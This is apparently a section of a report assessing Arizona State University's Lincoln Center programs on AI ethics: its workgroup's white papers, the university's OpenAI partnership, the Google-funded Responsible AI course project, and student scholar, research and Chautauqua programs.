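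How practice is structured can still matter. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested math practice that required students to show mastery. The most encouraging results on a later test came from combining this requirement with AI help, but they were only marginally significant and mostly concerned material the students had practiced. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, meaning within a quarter of a standard deviation, on the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam.

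AI can help students learn, but this does not refute Stancliff, because a tutor explains things and sets problems, whereas a chatbot that drafts an essay lets the student avoid writing it. Exam scores may also miss a slow loss of writing ability. A better test would assign some students to draft with a chatbot for a year and others to draft without one, then have everyone write an essay unaided for graders who don't know which group each student was in.

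### The case against adoption

Some scholars would object that the workgroup concedes too much by teaching students to use AI well. In *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, Guest, Suarez and colleagues compare academia's treatment of AI companies with its past acceptance of the tobacco and petroleum industries' thinking. They also argue that phrases like "generative AI" impede scholarly discussion. They criticize academia as a whole, not this center, but the argument extends easily to AI literacy. Sensible advice on using AI might still teach students that using it is normal, as a course on smoking in moderation might do for smoking.

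In partial reply, the workgroup agrees that the vocabulary is a problem, and it counts knowing when not to use AI as part of literacy. Others who teach related subjects are moving in the same direction. McElroy (2026), in *Media quiteracy and the role of AI refusal in information literacy programs*, allows for refusal in what librarians teach, and *AI is Manna for Writing Studies* describes a "Refuse AI" movement among writing scholars.

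The abstract of *Escaping Flatland* ends with the question of how to empower students "if these technologies are here to stay". Crow had used the same phrase, without the "if", when ASU announced its partnership with OpenAI. This is a sensible premise for a paper on teaching, since an instructor cannot cancel the university's contract. But it leaves out whether the university should have signed the contract, which is what the critics most want to discuss.

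### Working inside an OpenAI partner

Under its partnership with OpenAI, ASU gained access to ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for organizations, and invited faculty and staff to propose uses in teaching, research and administration (ASU News, *A new collaboration with OpenAI charts the future of AI*, 2024). Fortune reported plans for a personalized AI tutor that would help with writing, among other things. By the time OpenAI launched ChatGPT Edu, its version for universities, ASU had started more than 200 projects and had helped inform the new product. The number of projects had passed 500 by January 2026. In OpenAI's publicity, ASU's vice provost for undergraduate education says that training students to use AI is essential to their future success at work.

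The workgroup's members therefore work for a university that has a stake in AI going well. In the two ASU News interviews about their papers, nobody mentions OpenAI. Proferes called ASU "so far ahead of the curve", and Duarte said the group's work helped an early adopter set an example. People are unlikely to criticize a university's business partner in its own news service, so the interviews are weak evidence of what the members think. The partnership did not stop the group from writing about refusal while ASU's guiding tenets described AI as a "powerful and enduring force", but it may have made the group less inclined to apply the idea to ASU's own contract.

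The group also has no formal say in what ASU adopts. That role belongs to a separate committee, which, according to ASU's *Faculty Ethics Committee* page, advises the university's technology office, reviews AI tools from proposal to implementation, and helps write the guidelines. None of the four members listed on the page belongs to the workgroup. The committee's six design principles include a commitment to remove technologies that fall short of ASU's ethical standards, which is close to the refusal the workgroup has in mind. The principles also share themes with the white papers, such as human autonomy and continual reflection, but these themes appear in most statements on AI ethics.

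There is no evidence that the papers changed any ASU policy. They could reach classrooms through the writing program Stancliff runs, but no public record shows that they changed the program's rules.

There is also no evidence that other scholars have cited the papers. Sciety, a website that gathers discussion of preprints, lists no comments on *AI and Higher Education*, but this is weak evidence because many preprints attract none. The only visible response from outside ASU is a blog post, *ASU workgroup addresses ethical questions about the use of AI* (Currier, 2024), which reposted part of the university's announcement five days after it came out.

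## Courses and student programs on AI

The center's main AI course began with a gift from Google to the National Humanities Center (NHC), which used the money to help professors around the country design undergraduate courses on responsible AI, meaning AI developed and used with attention to its ethical and social effects. The center also runs a scholars program, supervises undergraduate research and takes students to a summer lecture series. AI has come up often in all three, but none is only about AI.

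### The Responsible AI Curriculum Design Project

The National Humanities Center (NHC) announced the project in February 2022, following a 2021 conference on AI and the humanities. The NHC's *New NHC Program Will Help Universities Develop Responsible AI Courses* (2022) lists fifteen partner institutions, including ASU, Duke, the liberal arts colleges Bowdoin and Swarthmore, and Johnson C. Smith University, a historically Black university. Only people working at institutions that already sponsored the NHC could apply. The announcement doesn't give the size of Google's gift, which funded only part of the program, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Zimmer to develop Responsible AI course*.

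Faculty met at the National Humanities Center for a week in June 2022 to discuss how AI affects society and how to teach the subject. They then had to write course descriptions, learning goals and syllabi, and their institutions had to offer the courses to undergraduates in 2023–24. The center's *Responsible AI Project (2021–2024)* reports 23 participants and 15 new courses, though it lists 17 courses because one professor at the University of Utah taught three. Judging by their titles, the courses had little in common beyond a shared theme. Rice's was about health, Duke's was about literature and film, and one of Utah's taught writing.

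### Human Impacts of Artificial Intelligence

ASU's contribution was Human Impacts of Artificial Intelligence, which the NHC lists for fall 2023. Gaymon Bennett and Erica O'Neil spent more than a year developing the course, according to ASU News (2023). They drew partly on topics that undergraduates had identified in supervised research. Some of these students worked with O'Neil, and others, from ASU Online, worked with Sean Kenney, the center's education program manager. Using student research to develop the course fits the center's idea of co-creation.

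The plan covered AI's ethical and cultural implications and its influence on politics and the economy. Students would try AI tools, identify where algorithms already shape their lives, and examine the effects through community-oriented research. For example, a student might notice that an app sets the pay for each food delivery, then ask drivers how they decide which jobs to take.

O'Neil particularly wanted humanities students to take part. She argued that teaching these skills only in advanced science and engineering courses "cuts off so many voices" from the ethical debate. This is a good argument for the course, since a history major is unlikely to take advanced machine learning but will still deal with employers, banks and schools that use it.

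ASU's announcement describes these aims but doesn't include a reading list, assignments or enrollment figures. A syllabus presumably exists, because the NHC required one. The NHC names both Bennett and O'Neil as instructors, but Bennett was seriously ill by then, so O'Neil may have done most of the teaching.

### Assessment of the first courses

The NHC planned to bring the faculty back in spring or summer 2024 to assess the courses' impact on their campuses. But Google funded a second phase before such an assessment could have been completed. ASU announced its part in the new phase in April 2024, when eight of the 17 courses were still in their first semester.

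The NHC calls the first phase a success and cites the new courses as its outcome. Creating them was an achievement, since many curriculum grants end with a report and no class. The courses show that the professors delivered what they had promised, but not that students learned to reason better about AI. Neither of the NHC's pages on the project includes results from the planned assessment. Every team had to write learning goals, so instructors could have measured progress inexpensively by setting the same short task in the first and last weeks, such as judging whether a school should buy a particular AI product, and comparing the answers.

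### The community college partner

In the second phase, the NHC funded four partnerships between its sponsors and either community colleges or minority-serving institutions. Faculty from the partner institutions would design a course together and teach it on their own campuses in 2025–26. They would also meet online every month and write open-access teaching materials for the NHC to publish. The NHC wanted to spread AI teaching beyond the universities that could apply in the first phase. This seems sensible, because community colleges teach many students who never take a course at a university like Duke.

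Sources give two accounts of who ASU's partner was. In April 2024, ASU News named Mesa Community College and reported that Dave Yount, a philosophy professor there, would develop courses with Sarah Florini, and that Paulette Stevenson, who directed the writing programs, would collaborate. Mesa's website repeated the report, citing ASU News. The Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics' *Responsible AI Curriculum*, a project page that lists Florini and O'Neil as co-directors, also still names Mesa.

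But the National Humanities Center's *Responsible AI Project (2024–2026)* does not list Mesa among the nine participants. The only Arizona community college it lists is Chandler-Gilbert, which is in the same college district as Mesa. The NHC's list is probably more reliable, because the NHC runs the project and the pages that name Mesa all go back to the April 2024 announcement. The partner most likely changed after that announcement, but nobody has publicly explained why.

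It is unclear whether the course ran at ASU or at either college. On its page, the NHC still describes the 2025–26 courses in the future tense and lists none of the open-access materials it promises. The first phase's page has a materials section, so one may be added for the second.

### Google's influence on the courses

Google sells AI, so it has an interest in what students learn about the ethics of AI, and professors who hope for a third round of funding have an incentive to please it. In its 2024 announcement, ASU told students to expect AI teaching "developed in direct collaboration with leading experts and technologists at Google". This is a more direct concern, because a company that helps to write a course about its own industry has much more influence over it than one that only pays for it.

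The NHC does not describe Google as having such a role. It says professors develop the courses together and learn from "guest scholars and experts", who may or may not include people from Google. Some course titles, such as Critical AI Studies at Davidson College and Equitable AI at George Mason University, also suggest that instructors felt free to criticize.

Florini's public comments are better evidence than titles. In CITI Program's *Fostering AI Literacy*, a podcast episode probably recorded in 2025, she advised listeners not to learn about AI from the companies that make it. She recommended two podcasts known for attacking the industry, *Tech Won't Save Us* and *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. She also directly criticized Google, whose DeepMind laboratory had reported finding 380,000 new materials. She asked how such a list helps the scientists who have to sort through it, and added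 that chemists had disputed how new some of the materials were. She praised another DeepMind project, AlphaFold, for its contributions to science. If she had been worried about offending Google, she could easily have criticized another company's product instead.

Florini's advice is hard to reconcile with the announcement about her own project. If Google's technologists did help develop the course, Florini, as its co-director, was relying on people she tells others not to learn from. The announcement seems more likely to have overstated Google's part, since nothing from the NHC supports that claim. However, what Florini assigns in class may differ from her advice on a podcast.

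Google's funding probably affects which courses exist more than what professors say in them. The NHC asked for courses on "developing responsible AI", which presupposes that someone will develop it. A professor could criticize Google harshly in such a course, but one who wanted to teach why universities should do without AI might not have applied. Comparing the 17 syllabi with those of similar courses without Google funding would show whether critical readings are rarer in the funded ones.

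A course like this can also be too skeptical of the industry. Florini told listeners to doubt companies that advertise PhD-level reasoning, and to give researchers six to nine months to find a new model's limits. Waiting for independent tests is still good advice, but the best models now do research-level work in several fields, so a course that taught students to dismiss claims of PhD-level reasoning would have misled them.

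### Lincoln Scholars

The Lincoln Scholars program has changed from a broad ethics seminar into a way to write a thesis on science and technology. In its older form, it gave scholarships to undergraduates who took a one-credit seminar in the fall and spring. Students from across ASU can apply, and the center gives out $30,000 in scholarships a year, according to the Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics' *Lincoln Scholars Program*. Split among 15 students, for instance, that would be $2,000 each, which is generous for a one-credit class. Sophia Page, who joined as a first-year student in 2022, found the program on ASU's scholarship portal while trying to avoid student debt. She told ASU News in *Lincoln Scholar spotlight* (2022) that the ethics course was part of the appeal.

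Faculty and community members spoke at the seminars, but students were supposed to do much of the talking. Kenney said in ASU News' *Lincoln Scholars program engages students in ethics and co-creative learning* (2021) that the center wanted students to learn from what their peers already knew, not just listen and take notes. In the second semester, the students worked together on a practical project.

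Faculty seem to have been more interested in technology than students were, judging by the program's lists of topics. Six of the eleven faculty-led discussions were about technology, including AI's effect on jobs, responsible AI development, and an analysis of TikTok's algorithm. Only two of the ten student research topics were about technology, one on social media and mental health and one on large language models in education. The others included foreign aid, landscaping, and whether diversity training works. The lists are short and may be incomplete, but the difference is consistent with the center's staff having chosen humane technology as a theme, while students came for ethics in general.

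The center's website menu now calls the program "Lincoln Scholars – Thesis Pathway". *Honors Thesis Pathways*, from ASU's Barrett Honors College, lists a Lincoln Scholars pathway in science and technology ethics on the Tempe campus for fall 2025. Barrett's pathways give students a structure for planning, writing and defending an honors thesis. It is unclear whether the scholarships continue, and the new format probably excludes most students outside the honors college.

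This change runs against the general direction of the center, which has dropped technology from its mission statement but added it to the title of its scholars program. The thesis also gives the center written work to judge. A student can attend a year of discussions without learning much, but a weak argument usually shows in a long piece of writing, especially when the student has to answer questions about it.

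The scholars defended their theses on April 10, 2026, at a free public event that lasted most of the day. Arizona State University's *2026 Science and Technology Ethics Thesis Defense Mini-Conference* (2026) advertised a year's original research on AI, bioethics and data privacy.

### Undergraduate research projects

Students could also do a semester of research under O'Neil's supervision. They shaped their own projects in consultation with her and could earn research credit or count the work toward honors requirements.

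Jose Gonzalez-Garduno, a computer science senior, studied AI in K–12 classrooms in the fall of 2022. He was the first in his family to go to college and had worked full time for five years, and he hoped the project would help him decide whether to specialize in AI. In ASU News' *Lincoln Center undergrad's project explores responsible AI, classroom technology* (2022), he wanted to know whether the benefits of tutoring software, which can motivate children with challenges and prizes, outweighed the harm to their privacy. Schools that hand out laptops to young children can learn much more about them than schools could before.

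His answer is not public. *Lincoln Center undergrad's project explores responsible AI, classroom technology*, a summary by ASU's Fulton Schools of Engineering, says he "found" that AI is changing education as a whole and that schools must keep the value of human interaction. But he had already made both points in the ASU News interview at the beginning of the semester, so the summary presents his starting assumptions as results.

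Kacy Hatfield, a digital culture student who graduated in May 2023, wrote a children's book about AI. She told ASU News that she wanted to help people feel less scared of machine learning, the technique by which computers learn patterns from data. A picture book may be a good way to do that, and writing one requires understanding the subject well enough to explain it in very few words. The book would help a child who thinks a chatbot is a monster, but some fears may be justified, such as a child's worry that a school laptop is being used to monitor them.

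Mannan Anand, a computer science student who enters hackathons, was one of three student scholars the center featured in May 2026. His project investigated AI in a legal setting. Ethics is useful to a programmer studying this subject because a tool that is right 95% of the time may be excellent for finding old cases but unacceptable for deciding who gets bail. The profile appeared a month after the thesis defenses, so the project may have been one of the theses.

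The center chose to publicize these three students, so they are probably more impressive than the typical participant. Two were computer science majors, which suggests the program introduced programmers to ethics as well as humanities students to technology.

### The Chautauqua partnership

The Chautauqua Institution's summer program in southwestern New York runs for nine weeks, each with a theme, and draws more than 100,000 people. David Lincoln went there with his family as a child, and he and Joan later spent their summers there, according to ASU News' *Students Teach and Learn at Chautauqua Institution* (2025). The center maintains this connection by sending students, faculty and staff every year.

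In October 2023, a group of students met Chautauqua's leaders in Washington, D.C., to redesign the partnership so that students would take a leading role. The following summer, they taught as well as attended during a week whose theme was "The AI Revolution". The technology journalist Joanna Stern opened the week with an introduction to AI, according to Tour Chautauqua's *Joanna Stern*. The Chautauquan Daily reported that the other speakers included Hollywood figures discussing what AI means for artists.

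The students designed a class on AI for people of different generations, and more than 70 people attended. Blake Su, one of the students, described its three sessions in ASU News' *Lincoln Scholars explore AI, humanities at Chautauqua lecture series* (2024). The first was an overview of AI, the second covered its future role, and the third covered how earlier technologies had changed people's lives. Each session began with the participants' own experiences, questions and misconceptions and moved on to harder topics. This let people with very different levels of knowledge join the same discussion, which Su found the main challenge in planning the class.

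The format also suited the teachers, undergraduates in business, biology and political science who had less expertise than the week's professional speakers but could get people talking. When an older woman asked Clara Kammerlander whether the students were bored among so many older people, Kammerlander replied that everyone there was still learning about AI. Su said participants had raised concerns that Su had never thought of.

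ASU News interviewed three of the student teachers but none of the people they taught, so it is hard to say what the audience learned. The student teachers gained something, if only from having to agree on what to include and explain it to strangers. Shravya Aragam returned to teach the next year.

On that visit to Chautauqua, in June 2025, Aragam and two other students gave presentations on sustainability and AI. Aragam's was about AI's impact on the environment. Brad Allenby, who had led the center's work on military technology, lectured on "AI and the Rise of the Cognitive Ecosystem". The partnership also brought Amen Ra Mashariki of the Bezos Earth Fund, which funds climate and nature projects, to ASU that spring. He spoke about how AI could help such projects.
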